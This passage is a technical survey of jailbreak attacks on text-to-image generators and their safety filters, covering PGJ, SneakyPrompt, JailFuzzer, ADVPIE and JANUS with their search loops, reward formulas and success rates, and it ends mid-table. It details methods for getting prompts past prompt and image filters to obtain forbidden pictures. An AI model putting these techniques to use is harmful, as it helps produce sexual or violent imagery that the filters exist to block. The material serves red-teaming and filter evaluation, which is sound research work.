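Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o as a filter by asking it whether the text contained harmful content, but PGJ's prompts are designed so that it doesn't. The filter might have done better if it had been asked what a picture drawn from the text would look like, because that question addresses the weakness that PGJ exploits. Huang and colleagues didn't try this.

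### What happens with a filter in place

Several teams have since rerun PGJ as a baseline for their own attacks, which gives them some incentive to see it do badly. But unlike the original study, their experiments check whether the picture is harmful, and some also include results for unaltered prompts.

*T2I-RiskyPrompt* tested PGJ in 2025 on Stable Diffusion 1.4, a model from 2022, using 700 risky prompts and four filters. An attempt counted as a success if at least one of two pictures was risky. Against a word-list filter, PGJ succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 2% for unaltered prompts. Against a text classifier, the rates were 27% and 19%. With all four filters together, two for prompts and two for pictures, PGJ succeeded 5% of the time and unaltered prompts almost never did. PGJ therefore helps against filters, but these rates are far below 91.5%.

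The word list was unusually effective against bloody content, where PGJ succeeded only 10% of the time, compared with 40% for explicit sexual content. The list's entry for "red liquid" may have caught some of the substitutes PGJ relies on.

Li and colleagues ran the missing experiment for SDXL by putting a real prompt filter in front of it. They had GPT-5.4 rewrite 150 unsafe prompts, 120 of them sexual, using PGJ's method. A small text classifier let through 61% of the rewritten prompts, and ShieldGemma, a language model trained as a safety filter, let through 37%. They then checked one picture per prompt with two image classifiers. Between 11% and 23% of the prompts gave an unsafe picture, depending on the filter and the image classifier.

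These figures let us assess PGJ's two tasks separately. Of the prompts that passed a filter, between 27% and 39% produced an unsafe picture on SDXL, so the language model's prediction about the picture was right roughly a third of the time. Some of the failures may come from SDXL or the image classifiers, since Li and colleagues don't report how often the original prompts would have worked on an unfiltered SDXL. PGJ was still the strongest of the five older attacks on most combinations of filter and generator they tested.

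### Newer image models

Li and colleagues tested PGJ on GPT-Image-2, a commercial OpenAI model from 2026. Of PGJ's prompts, 78% passed, but only 2% or 4%, depending on the classifier, produced an unsafe picture on the first try. With four pictures per prompt, the rate rose to 20% or 22%. The sample was small, since all the percentages are multiples of 1/45, which suggests 45 prompts, so 2% would be a single picture.

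Mou and colleagues ran PGJ on five models from 2025 and 2026, using 200 texts. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they also submitted the unaltered prompts. A judge model classified each picture as harmful or not.

| Model | Unaltered: pictures returned | Unaltered: harmful | PGJ: pictures returned | PGJ: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 15 | 7 | 140 | 32 |
| Wan2.7 | 184 | 27 | 195 | 35 |
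| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 185 | 63 | 197 | 48 |
| HiDream | 196 | 32 | 200 | 17 |
| FLUX.2 | 200 | 88 | 200 | 34 |

PGJ helped a lot on GPT-Image-2, which refused most of the unaltered prompts, and a little on Wan2.7. It backfired on the other three models, which returned a picture for nearly every unaltered prompt. Disguising the prompts could gain almost nothing on those models, and the rewriting removed some of the harmful content. On FLUX.2, the number of harmful pictures fell from 88 to 34. The judge also rated the pictures as less severe on all five models.

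The table also shows that counting only the prompts that pass can be misleading. By that measure, PGJ would score 100% on FLUX.2 and HiDream, but submitting the original prompts unchanged would also score 100% or very nearly that.

However, the source texts were unfavourable to PGJ. Mou and colleagues took them from a dataset of hate speech, so they are hateful statements rather than descriptions of scenes, and an insult has no colour or shape for a language model to match. The results are therefore better evidence of how PGJ handles text about things that can't be seen than of how it would perform with blood or nudity on the same models.

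The most striking rerun for nudity is by Kharlapenko and colleagues, who reproduced PGJ at 96% on SDXL, close to the original 100%, but got 0% on DALL·E 3. There were no successes on DALL·E 3 by either human review or the method's own measure, so stricter counting can't fully explain the result. Huang and colleagues had reported 0.605 for sexual content on the same model two years earlier. In between, the metaphor attack paper reported 45% on a small mixed sample.

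OpenAI may have tightened DALL·E 3's safeguards in the meantime. Kharlapenko and colleagues observe that prompts which once worked on commercial systems often stop working because developers patch the systems. The rerun also used a different language model to rewrite the prompts, because GPT-4 now refuses to do so. Weaker phrases from that model could also have lowered the rate. The 96% on SDXL doesn't rule this out, since an unfiltered model will draw nudity whether the prompt disguises it well or poorly.

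Kharlapenko and colleagues' own attack, which learns from scores for the pictures it gets back, did sometimes work on DALL·E 3. Human reviewers confirmed success rates of up to 13% on DALL·E 3 and two newer commercial models. Kharlapenko and colleagues also found several other kinds of content easy to obtain from DALL·E 3, so the zero success rate for nudity doesn't extend to violence or self-injury.

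## Using the generated image to score each attempt

PGJ makes only one attempt, but an attacker who checks the returned image can try again with different wording. The first automated attack to do this against safety filters was SneakyPrompt, which Yang and colleagues released as a preprint before PGJ, in May 2023, and presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024.

### The loop

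Suppose a service bans cats and dogs, and the target prompt is "a tabby cat asleep on a windowsill". Before the search starts, the program runs this sentence through a public CLIP text encoder on the attacker's own computer and stores the embedding. Then it repeats the following steps:

1. A small neural network, called the policy network, proposes a new wording.
2. The program submits the wording to the service.
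3. If a picture comes back, CLIP's image encoder converts it into an embedding, and the program computes the cosine similarity between this embedding and the stored one.
4. If the similarity is at least 0.26, the search ends.
5. If the similarity is lower, or if the service refused the request, the program adjusts the policy network and returns to step 1.

The search is limited to 60 queries. If no picture scores at least 0.26, the program returns the accepted prompt whose picture scored highest. The attack is black-box, and it handles refusals the same way whether the filter runs before or after the generator.

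### What each attempt earns

The adjustment in step 5 uses reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a network gets a numerical reward for each action and becomes more likely to repeat the well-rewarded ones. In the notation of the earlier definition, where $F = 1$ means that the filter blocks the request, the reward for attempt number $q$ is

$$r_q = \begin{cases} \cos(M(p_a),\, p_t) & \text{if } F(M, p_a) = 0 \\[4pt] -\dfrac{q}{10\,Q} & \text{if } F(M, p_a) = 1 \end{cases}$$

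Here $Q$ is the query limit, and the cosine is the CLIP similarity between the new image and the target prompt.

With $Q = 60$, the penalty for a block is 6/600, or 0.01, at attempt 6 and 0.1 at attempt 60. Suppose attempt 7 is not blocked and produces a picture of a cushion on a windowsill. The reward is the picture's score, 0.19, and the search continues. If attempt 8 produces a picture that scores 0.27, the score passes the threshold and the search ends.

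After each attempt, the program takes one step to reduce the loss

$$\text{loss} = -r_q \ln P,$$

where $P$ is the probability that the policy network gave to the wording it just tried. A positive reward makes that wording more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The reward also scales the step, so the cushion picture counts 19 times as much as the refusal at attempt 6. Any picture at all counts as progress under this rule, even one without a cat, though a picture closer to the target counts for more.

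The penalty for a refusal depends only on how many queries the program has used. Yang and colleagues penalized late refusals more heavily because each query may cost money. But this means the same blocked wording is penalized 60 times as heavily at the end of a search as at the start, and at any given point, a wording that nearly passed gets the same penalty as one that openly asks for a cat.

The published pseudocode can't be exactly what the team ran. One of its rules ends the search when the reward changes by the same amount twice in a row. Three consecutive refusals always meet this condition, since the penalty grows by exactly 1/600 with each refusal. Another rule widens the search after five consecutive refusals, but the first rule would always end the search before then. The main text instead describes the first rule as a check on whether three rewards are nearly equal, which would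 let a run of refusals continue.

### Scoring pictures and scoring text

To find out what the image contributes, Yang and colleagues compared this reward with a text-only one, which measures how close the attack prompt's embedding is to the target prompt's. The program can compute the text-only reward on the attacker's computer, so it contacts the service only when a wording is close enough, and it stops as soon as one gets through.

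The table shows results against Stable Diffusion's original filter for both rewards, three simpler searches and three attacks designed for text classifiers. The target prompts came from a set of 200 that ChatGPT wrote. The filter blocked 63% of that set in its original form. The distance columns use the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how much two sets of pictures differ. Here, the two sets are each attack's pictures and 1,000 pictures that Stable Diffusion produced from the target prompts with the filter switched off. A lower number means a closer match.

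| Method | Passed once | Passed on reuse | Queries | Distance, first use | Distance, reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt, scoring pictures | 100% | 69% | 9.5 | 108 | 149 |
| SneakyPrompt, scoring text | 96.4% | 55% | 2.2 | 149 | 165 |
| Brute force | 100% | 61% | 1,094 | 128 | 152 |
| Beam search | 87% | 46% | 405 | 133 | 164 |
| Greedy search | 78% | 37% | 189 | 138 | 164 |
| TextFooler | 99% | 29% | 28 | 149 | 166 |
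| TextBugger | 100% | 39% | 41 | 166 | 179 |
| BAE | 94% | 27% | 43 | 159 | 169 |

For scale, the 1,000 unfiltered pictures are at a distance of 113 from a large collection of real sensitive images, compared with 299 for pictures of cats and dogs.

These figures are the same in the preprint and the published version, but the "passed" columns are defined differently. In the preprint, Yang and colleagues count the attack prompts that pass the filter and keep the forbidden content, then divide by the number of queries. That can't be right, because a method that averages 9.5 queries would score closer to 10% than the reported 100%. In the published version, they count the attack prompts that pass the filter and divide by the number of attack prompts. This fits the numbers, but under this definition 100% doesn't show that every picture had the forbidden content, or even that every picture reached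 0.26. The evidence on content comes from the distances and from the average CLIP similarity, which was 0.289 for this filter, compared with 0.298 for pictures from the unaltered target prompts with the filter off.

Scoring the text instead of the generated image takes far fewer queries (2.2 rather than 9.5) and fails on only a few more prompts. The main drawback is that the images match the target set less closely, with their distance from it rising from 108 to 149. A text embedding can show that an encoder treats two phrases alike, but it can't show what the generator will draw from them.

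The two versions differed in more than the reward. Yang and colleagues list a limit of 30 queries for the text-scoring version instead of 60, and a pool of 625 candidate pieces of text instead of 29,127. In a separate test, they found that a larger pool increased both the number of queries and the success rate on reuse, so some of the gap in those two columns may come from the pool. Pool size made little difference to how closely the pictures matched in that test, so the distances are better evidence that scoring the picture helps.

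*JANUS* (Zheng, He and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison using its own attack. The attack gives a reward only when a prompt gets past the filters, and the reward is larger when a classifier rates the picture as more harmful. The researchers replaced the classifier's score with a fixed reward and changed nothing else. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, the success rate fell from 44.5% to 32.3%, counting a success when at least one of eight pictures was unsafe and passed the filters. Scoring the pictures helped, but the success rate was still nearly three-quarters as high when the only feedback was whether a prompt had passed.

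### How much the search learns

Brute force also checks the generated image, but it tries wordings at random without using earlier results to choose the next one. With a limit of 5,000 queries instead of 60, it too got past the filter for every prompt, but it needed about 1,094 queries on average, 115 times as many as SneakyPrompt.

A reduction that large is surprising, because the policy network starts out random and gets only about one small adjustment per query. Nine or ten adjustments is little training for choosing among tens of thousands of candidates. Yang and colleagues credit the rules for stopping early as well as the learning, and their comparison with brute force doesn't separate the two. The shorter searches didn't produce worse pictures, since SneakyPrompt's distance from the target set was 108, compared with 128 for brute force.

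The beam and greedy searches build a wording piece by piece, keeping whatever brings its embedding closest to that of the target prompt. They used fewer queries than brute force but did worse on every other measure. As with the text-scoring reward, a wording whose embedding is close to the target's doesn't necessarily pass the filter and produce the right picture.

Feedback on the picture isn't enough either if the search doesn't account for the filter. Yang and colleagues also tested a method that Maus and colleagues had designed for models without filters, which optimises prompts to produce a chosen kind of picture. It produced no forbidden pictures in 5,000 queries.

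The attacker doesn't need the target model's own text encoder to score attempts. SneakyPrompt needed 9.6 queries when Yang and colleagues scored pictures with the CLIP encoder that Stable Diffusion uses, and 9.5 with a different encoder. Both versions got past the filter every time, but the matching encoder brought the pictures somewhat closer to the target set, at a distance of 97 instead of 108.

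### Using the same prompt again

An attack prompt is more useful if it works repeatedly, because the attacker can then skip the search or share the prompt with others. Yang and colleagues resubmitted the prompts that had succeeded once, starting each image from new random noise. SneakyPrompt's prompts passed the filter again 69% of the time, compared with between 27% and 39% for the three text attacks.

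Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the change. The text attacks make small edits or use synonyms, so a prompt that says "kitty" instead of "cat" will usually still produce a cat that the filter recognises. If the search tries enough such prompts, one will eventually produce a picture that the filter misses, but the filter will usually catch the next picture from the same prompt. Brute force, which makes larger changes but doesn't learn from earlier attempts, had a 61% success rate on reuse. Most of SneakyPrompt's advantage over the text attacks therefore doesn't depend on the policy network.

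SneakyPrompt's own results also depend partly on luck, because its search stops at the first picture that scores above 0.26 and so favours prompts whose one picture happened to turn out well. When the prompts were reused, the distance from the target set rose from 108 to 149, the same distance as the text-scoring version had on first use.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve this problem. Yang and colleagues varied it between 0.22 and 0.30 and found that higher values produced pictures closer to the target set but required more queries. The success rate on reuse also fell, because the filter catches pictures more easily when they resemble the target more closely.

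On DALL·E 2, whose filter was unknown to the researchers, SneakyPrompt found a passing prompt 57% of the time and needed about 24 queries. TextBugger succeeded 1% of the time, and TextFooler and BAE never did. All of SneakyPrompt's successful prompts passed again on reuse, as one would expect if the service mainly checked the text. But the images changed considerably, with the distance rising from 164 to 225, so passing the filter again didn't guarantee the same content. The conference's reviewers were concerned that the study tested only one commercial filter, DALL·E 2's. Yang and colleagues replied that many other services charged too much or had no well-documented programming interface.

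### High similarity without the forbidden content

The score is the weakest part of the loop because CLIP similarity measures how well a picture matches the whole target prompt, and the forbidden content may be only a small part of that prompt.

A toy example shows how this can mislead the search. Suppose embeddings have two numbers, the first for cats and the second for windowsills, and the target prompt "a cat on a windowsill" is at (3, 4). A picture of an empty windowsill, at (0, 1), has a similarity of 0.8, while a picture of a cat in a field, at (1, 0), has a similarity of 0.6. The program would rank the empty windowsill higher, although only the cat picture breaks the rule.

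The filter in this example compares the picture with the word "cat" alone, at (1, 0), and gives the empty windowsill a similarity of 0. A picture that keeps the scene but drops the cat therefore does well on both the attack's score and the filter. Stable Diffusion's original filter works in the same way, with a short list of forbidden concepts. SneakyPrompt achieved an average similarity of 0.289 against it, but this figure needs caution because some of the similarity could come from parts of the prompt that were never forbidden.

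Zheng and colleagues raise the same objection with a more realistic case, in which a picture of a clothed person can score highly against a text that asks for a nude one. Their experiments also show that the score doesn't always match the outcome. They ran SneakyPrompt and PGJ on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo with a prompt filter and an image filter, using 200 prompts written by users of a model-sharing site.

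| Attack | Passed the prompt filter | CLIP similarity to target | Successful within eight pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 34% | 0.32 | 11.2% |
| PGJ | 33% | 0.23 | 17.2% |

SneakyPrompt's images matched the target prompts much better than PGJ's, as measured by CLIP, and about as many of its prompts passed the first filter. But PGJ, which doesn't use the generated images, succeeded more often. On DALL·E 3, SneakyPrompt succeeded 0.7% of the time and PGJ 2.1%, too few successes to rank the two methods.

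CLIP similarity was somewhat useful as a guide in these experiments. Zheng and colleagues' own attack had both the highest similarity on Stable Diffusion 3.5, at 0.37, and the highest success rate. In SneakyPrompt, choosing pictures by CLIP similarity also brought them closer to the target set on a measure that doesn't use CLIP. The score seems to distinguish a roughly correct picture from an irrelevant one, but it is much less reliable for checking whether the one detail that matters is present.

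Research on ordinary picture quality has also found CLIP insensitive to errors. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) used CLIP and TIFA, a test that checks separately for each thing a prompt asks for, to evaluate pictures from a model that its developers had altered to make it safer. TIFA scores showed that the alteration had badly damaged some categories, such as food, but the average CLIP similarity stayed at about 0.30 in every category. An attacker therefore can't rely on CLIP to detect that a picture shows a cushion instead of the cat it was supposed to show.

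One remedy is to separate the harmful part of the score from the rest. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (Cao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) trained a small network to split a picture's CLIP embedding into two parts, one for harmful content and one for everything else. It was trained on pairs of pictures, one safe and one unsafe, from variations on the same original prompt. The first part had to rank the unsafe picture above the safe one, and the second had to stay the same for both. In the toy example, this amounts to reading the number for cats separately from the number for windowsills.

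Cao and colleagues also switched to comparing the new picture with reference pictures instead of the words of the target prompt. They got the references by running that prompt on a model without safeguards, so the references show how a different model would draw the scene.

### What a refusal reveals

A blocked attempt returns no picture to score. SneakyPrompt gives it a lower reward than any attempt that returns a picture, however irrelevant the picture is. Early in a search against a strict filter, most attempts may be blocked, and the policy network can learn from them only which wordings to avoid.

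Cao and colleagues dispute this ranking. They argue that a refusal suggests the picture probably did contain forbidden content, which is part of what the attacker wants. Their own attack ranks a harmful picture that gets through above both a refusal and a harmless picture, but doesn't rank those two against each other. For the windowsill prompt, a refusal might mean that the image filter caught an unmistakable cat, whereas a picture of a cushion shows that the generator drew no cat.

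This argument is stronger for filters that check pictures. When a prompt filter refuses a request, the attacker learns something about the wording, but not how the picture would have looked. An attacker with black-box access often can't tell which filter blocked the attempt.

Some later attacks use more information from each refusal. *SneakyPrompt* records only that a prompt was refused, but the attack in *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025) also records the filter's reason. It gives this reason and up to ten recent failures to a language model, which writes the next attempt. Once a prompt passes, the program still uses CLIP similarity to decide whether the picture is close enough. The extra information is available only if the filter gives reasons, and a service can withhold them by responding to every blocked request with the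 same message.

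## Vision-language models as judges of the image

A service can withhold its reasons for refusing a prompt, but whenever it returns a picture, the attacker can use another model to analyze it. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input and answers in text, can act as a judge model that rates how harmful a picture is and can also give a reason. Suppose a service bans cats, and an attack prompt produces a cushion on a windowsill. CLIP gives only one number for how well the picture matches the target prompt, such as 0.19. A judge model can return the comment that the picture has no cat in it, which a language model can use to write the next prompt.

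### Searching by hand

In the Adversarial Nibbler contest, whose first round ran from July to October 2023, people did all of this themselves. They could look at the pictures, change the prompt and try again as often as they liked. According to Quaye and colleagues, 214 people tried at least one prompt, and 88 of them submitted 1,518 pairs of prompt and picture. Participants tried about 12,000 different prompts, about ten for each one they submitted. One participant tried about 7,200 prompts and supplied more than a third of the submissions.

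Five professional raters then checked each pair. A participant earned 0.2 points for every rater who considered the prompt safe and the picture unsafe, up to 1 point per pair. An openly violent prompt with a violent picture earned nothing. The contest multiplied each participant's total by a creativity score, which was higher for a more varied set of prompts.

The raters mostly agreed with participants about sexually explicit content but not about stereotypes and bias. Participants labelled 821 pictures as sexually explicit, and at least three of the five raters applied that label to 769. Participants labelled 407 pictures as showing stereotypes or bias, and at least three raters applied that label to 3. Quaye and colleagues suspect that people's backgrounds strongly affect what they see as a stereotype. If so, the labels from a judge model with one fixed standard will differ from many people's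 on this kind of harm, even if the model recognises what is in the image accurately.

Checking the contest submissions was also slow. A rater spent about five minutes on each pair, for a total of more than 600 hours. Quaye and colleagues considered it infeasible to collect such data at 100 times the scale.

Language models can write many variations on prompts that people find. In *From Seed to Harvest*, Quaye, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 prompts from four rounds of the contest and had four language models vary them using seven strategies that participants had described. This produced 27,650 new prompts and more than 138,000 pictures. Depending on the image classifier, 12% to 36% of the pictures counted as unsafe, about the same as for the human prompts. But the language models didn't see any pictures, so they couldn't revise a prompt after looking at the result, as participants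 could.

### JailFuzzer

*Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2024) automated that step. Its system, JailFuzzer, borrows from fuzz testing, which feeds altered inputs to software until one breaks it. A vision-language model first checks whether the returned picture matches the prompt. If it doesn't, for example because the service returned a black rectangle, the system treats the request as blocked by a filter. Otherwise, CLIP measures the picture's similarity to the target prompt, and the search ends once the score reaches 0.26, the threshold that SneakyPrompt uses.

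After a failure, the vision-language model drafts several new prompts, drawing on up to five that worked for similar targets. A second language model uses examples of earlier successes and failures to estimate which draft is most likely to work, and only that draft goes to the service.

Dong and colleagues kept CLIP for the similarity check because the vision-language model gave inconsistent answers. They also tried a version in which the vision-language model did everything, including deciding when to stop. This version succeeded less often and needed more queries, partly because the model counted pictures that didn't match the target as successes. They used LLaVA-1.5 and ShareGPT4V, both from 2023. Both were much better at detecting whether a picture had been returned than whether it matched the target.

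Against Stable Diffusion 1.4's built-in filter, JailFuzzer found a passing prompt for every target, with an average of 7 queries. Without its memory of earlier prompts, it succeeded 82% of the time and needed 12 queries. But giving the vision-language model 20 earlier successes instead of five cut the success rate to about 50%, which Dong and colleagues attribute to the longer input confusing the model. Against a filter that bans cats and dogs, JailFuzzer succeeded 97% of the time with about 10 queries, although the researchers had to tell the models what kind of filter it was.

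The similarity check was not enough against defences that return a harmless picture instead of a refusal, because such a picture can still score above 0.26, which would end the search without a forbidden image. To test three of these defences, Dong and colleagues also required image classifiers to find harmful content. With that change, JailFuzzer succeeded 81% to 94% of the time.

### A test that starts from harmless prompts

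The judge model in ADVPIE, a system from September 2026, rates harm directly. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) present the system in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models* as a way for developers to find implicit prompts before users do. Unlike the attacks described so far, ADVPIE has no target prompt. GPT-4o wrote 30 harmless starting prompts for each of 11 categories of harm, and from each prompt ADVPIE searches for any harmful image it can reach within 20 rounds.

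In each round, the generator draws three pictures, and the judge, a small open model from Google called Gemma 3, picks the most harmful one. It rates the text and the picture separately, giving each a label of safe or unsafe, a score between −1 and 1, a category of harm and a written reason. A second model, LLaVA, writes the next prompt using these ratings, the prompts that have led to the most harmful pictures so far, and a comparison of the two latest rounds. Neither model's parameters change during the search, so everything the system learns is in its record of earlier rounds.

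The system combines the two scores into one:

$$s = 0.8\, s_{\text{image}} - 0.2\, s_{\text{text}}$$

Because the formula subtracts the text score, harmless wording raises the total. Some invented ratings show what this rewards:

| Prompt and picture | Text score | Image score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless-sounding prompt, harmful picture | −0.5 | 0.6 | 0.58 |
| Openly harmful prompt, more harmful picture | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
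| Openly harmful prompt, extreme picture | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| Harmless prompt, harmless picture | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.04 |

The harmless-sounding prompt scores higher than the open request at 0.8, although its picture is less harmful. But it scores lower than the open request with the extreme picture, because an extra 0.1 of harm in the picture offsets an extra 0.4 in the text. Equal weights would prevent this but cause a worse problem. The harmless prompt with the harmless picture would then score 0.4, well above the 0.1 for the extreme picture, and the search could achieve good scores with pleasant prompts for pleasant pictures. Ma and colleagues say they favoured the image score to keep the search from becoming too cautious.

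The formula alone therefore can't keep the search away from explicit requests. When testing open models, Ma and colleagues also ran a text filter in every round and discarded the prompts it flagged as explicit. On a commercial service they relied on the service's own filter, which let through some of their published prompts that describe bloodshed outright.

If a service refuses a prompt, ADVPIE marks the wording as too explicit and steers away from it. But an image filter may have caused the refusal, which is the same objection Cao and colleagues raise against SneakyPrompt.

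### Standard and safety-trained models

In the main results, an attempt counted as a success if OpenAI's moderation tool rated the prompt safe and an image evaluator flagged at least one of the three pictures. Gemma, one of the evaluators, also guided the search, so ADVPIE could have found prompts that exploited Gemma's errors. The table uses ratings from LLaVA Guard, a safety model that had no part in the search. The two standard models had no special safety training, while the two "Safe" models had further training to avoid harmful pictures.

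| Target model | ART | FLIRT | ADVPIE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| FLUX.1-schnell | 31% | 41% | 50% |
| Safe Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16% | 24% | 25% |
| Safe Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 15% | 21% | 24% |

These are shares of all attempts, including early rounds in which the prompt has barely changed from its harmless starting version. They also depend heavily on the evaluator. By majority vote, three human annotators judged only 11% to 15% of a sample of ADVPIE's attempts successful, and the safety-trained models showed no clear advantage.

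ADVPIE clearly outperforms FLIRT, an older attack that reuses its own successful prompts as examples, on only one model, FLUX. FLIRT originally scored only the picture and tended to drift towards openly harmful prompts, so Ma and colleagues gave it a combined score for text and picture, like ADVPIE's, for the comparison. The narrow gap on the other three models may mean that much of ADVPIE's success comes from rating text and picture separately.

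The success rate on the safety-trained models was about half that on the standard ones. Safety training may explain this, but these models are also older and produce worse images. The experiment didn't include the original versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 for comparison. Ma and colleagues note that poor images from the safety-trained 1.5 model give the judge less to assess.

On Stable Diffusion's commercial service, where attacks also had to get past the company's own filter, ADVPIE succeeded 38% of the time and ART 30%. When Ma and colleagues let the search run past 20 rounds on Safe Stable Diffusion 2.1, the success rate kept rising until about round 250, so a developer who stops at 20 will underestimate how often the model can fail.

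The team removed parts of the feedback one at a time to find out which ones help. They tested each version with 600 attempts, using the sexual-content prompts on Safe Stable Diffusion 2.1. LLaVA Guard was one of the evaluators.

| Feedback to the model that writes the prompts | Prompt passed the text filter | Attempt succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 55% | 37% |
| Without written reasons | 47% | 29% |
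| Without the best earlier prompts and score comparisons | 38% | 21% |
| Only the picture itself | 48% | 26% |

Written reasons helped, but the record of what had worked mattered more. Without it, the system did worse than when it had no ratings or reasons. Ma and colleagues suggest that without examples, the writing model drifts towards prompts that are either ineffective or too explicit. That is plausible, since a critique can explain what is wrong with a prompt without giving much idea of how to write a better one. But the gap between 21% and 26% is only 26 attempts, and the 20 rounds of one search aren't independent, so chance could also explain it.

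### Rewarding the outcome

ADVPIE succeeds with any harmful picture, whereas a jailbreak has to deliver the content of a particular target prompt. JANUS, which Zheng and colleagues released in March 2026, keeps that requirement. In their view, earlier attacks fail because they optimise a proxy, such as the similarity between two texts, and a prompt can do very well on the proxy while the filter blocks it or the picture turns out harmless. They define success by three conditions on the whole system, filters included. With $F$, $M$, $p_a$ and $p_t$ as before, and $H$ for a classifier's rating of how harmful a picture is, the conditions are

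$$F(M, p_a) = 0, \qquad \mathrm{Sim}(M(p_a),\, p_t) \ge \tau_1, \qquad H(M(p_a)) \ge \tau_2,$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ are thresholds. The definition by Yang and colleagues combined matching and harm in the phrase "similar content". With separate conditions, a picture of a clothed person that CLIP matches to a request for a nude one fails the test of harm.

The reward is simpler than the definition. Apart from a term that keeps the search varied, it is $H$ for a picture that gets through and 0 for a block. Suppose a cat detector replaces the harm classifier and rates a cat at 0.9 and a cushion at 0.05. The reward for the cat is then 18 times the reward for the cushion. Under SneakyPrompt's reward, the same two pictures might get 0.27 and 0.19, which would steer the search toward the cat much less strongly.

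JANUS leaves similarity out of the reward because it builds it into the choice of wordings. The program draws some candidates from around the target prompt and others from around a version without the explicit words, and it uses the reward to adjust the mix. Drawing more from around the target prompt makes the pictures more harmful but gets more prompts blocked, and no fixed mix did as well as the learned one. Zheng and colleagues prove that the average candidate is at least as similar to the target prompt as the average candidate from the weaker of the two sources. This guarantee is modest because the weaker source can lose much of the target's meaning. If the target is "a cat on a windowsill", that source might be wordings of "on a windowsill". The proof also compares only texts, not pictures.

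Zheng and colleagues tested JANUS on the same 200 prompts as SneakyPrompt and PGJ. They again counted a success if at least one of eight pictures was unsafe and got through. This measure leaves out the similarity condition, which the paper reports separately.

With eight pictures per prompt, JANUS succeeded 43.15% of the time on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, compared with 25.3% for QFA, the best earlier attack, which makes no queries to the generator. With one picture per prompt, the rates were 12.4% and 9.85%, so much of JANUS's lead depends on repeated tries. Its biggest advantage was at the text filter, which passed 94% of its prompts but only 37% of QFA's. Among prompts that passed, 47% of JANUS's produced a successful picture within eight tries, slightly more than PGJ's 41%.

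The size of the improvement over QFA is uncertain because the published figures are inconsistent. Zheng and colleagues define the overall rate as the share of prompts that pass the text filter multiplied by the success rate among those prompts. For JANUS this gives 44%, close to the reported figure. For QFA it gives 10.6% rather than the reported 25.3%, though JANUS ranks first with either figure.

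Commercial services were much harder to jailbreak. JANUS succeeded within eight pictures on 3.39% of prompts on DALL·E 3 and 2.59% on Midjourney. It never succeeded on DALL·E 3 with a single picture. A second run on DALL·E 3, done to compare JANUS's components, succeeded on 1.39% of prompts.

The reward itself may be part of the problem on strict services. Only 13% of JANUS's prompts passed DALL·E 3's text filter, and the rest all earned 0, regardless of how close they had come. *Reason2Attack* (2025) reports the same difficulty in training a language model to write attack prompts through reinforcement learning: when only complete success was rewarded, rewards were too rare to teach the model much. The attack succeeded more often, and with fewer queries, when the model also earned rewards for intermediate qualities such as the prompt's length and its ability to avoid detection. These are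 proxies of the kind that Zheng and colleagues criticise. They can mislead the search, but they still provide some guidance when complete success is too rare to do so.

### Comparing the feedback signals

Each richer signal corrects a weakness of a simpler one but introduces its own errors. The figures below for each method's resource use come from different experiments and give only a rough idea of scale. SneakyPrompt's figures are averages against Stable Diffusion's original filter, while ADVPIE's is a fixed allowance for each starting prompt.

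| Feedback signal | Example | Cost of the search | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | PGJ | No queries | A wrong guess about how a phrase will look |
| Pass or block | SneakyPrompt, scoring text | 2.2 queries | A harmless picture that gets through |
| Similarity | SneakyPrompt, scoring pictures | 9.5 queries | A picture with the right scene but no forbidden content |
| Harm rating | JANUS | 88 seconds per success | A classifier's mistakes, or a harmful picture of something else |
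| Written critique | ADVPIE | 20 rounds of three pictures | A judge's mistakes, or a convincing but wrong reason |

An attacker who pays for each query, or who expects the service to close accounts after repeated refusals, may still prefer a simple signal. A developer testing their own model has neither problem and can generate 60 images for each starting prompt.

The more a search relies on its judge, the more the judge's errors matter. *MLLM-as-a-Judge for Image Safety without Human Labeling* (2025) found that vision-language models are unreliable judges when simply given a picture and a set of safety rules. Vague rules, such as a ban on "sexual images", led to poor verdicts, and details away from the centre of a picture could bias the answer. With a more careful procedure, a model with 76 billion parameters reached 95% accuracy on a detailed set of rules, but ADVPIE's judge has only 4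 billion parameters.

Even a small error rate can matter in a search, because the search selects for high scores. If a judge mistakes one kind of harmless picture for a harmful one, the system will store the prompt that produced it and generate similar prompts. A second judge offers some protection if it makes different mistakes. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which reports substantial disagreement among existing safety judges, had GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o rate each picture independently and kept only the ratings they agreed on. In a search, this would discard some real successes along with the false ones.

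Attackers can't always use the most capable models for these jobs. Dong and colleagues chose LLaVA and similar open models because the safeguards in GPT-4V stopped it from processing sensitive material. GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 also refused to write ADVPIE's prompts for Ma and colleagues.

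## What counts as a successful attack

Judge models can guide the search for attack prompts, and researchers also use them to measure how often an attack worked. Published success rates range from under 1% to 100%. Some of this spread reflects real differences between attacks and filters, but much of it comes from what each team counts as a success, how many tries it allows and which judge it uses.

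### What each rate counts

Suppose a service bans pictures of cats, and a researcher turns 100 target prompts into attack prompts and generates one picture from each. The filters let 80 through. By CLIP score, 60 of the 80 pictures are close enough to the target prompt, but half of those show only a cushion on a windowsill, so 30 show a cat. The researcher could report a success rate of 80%, 60% or 30%. Generating seven more pictures from each prompt might raise the number of prompts with at least one cat picture to 50.

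The main attacks each use a different rule:

| Attack | Passing the filters | Matching the target prompt | Harmful picture | Tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
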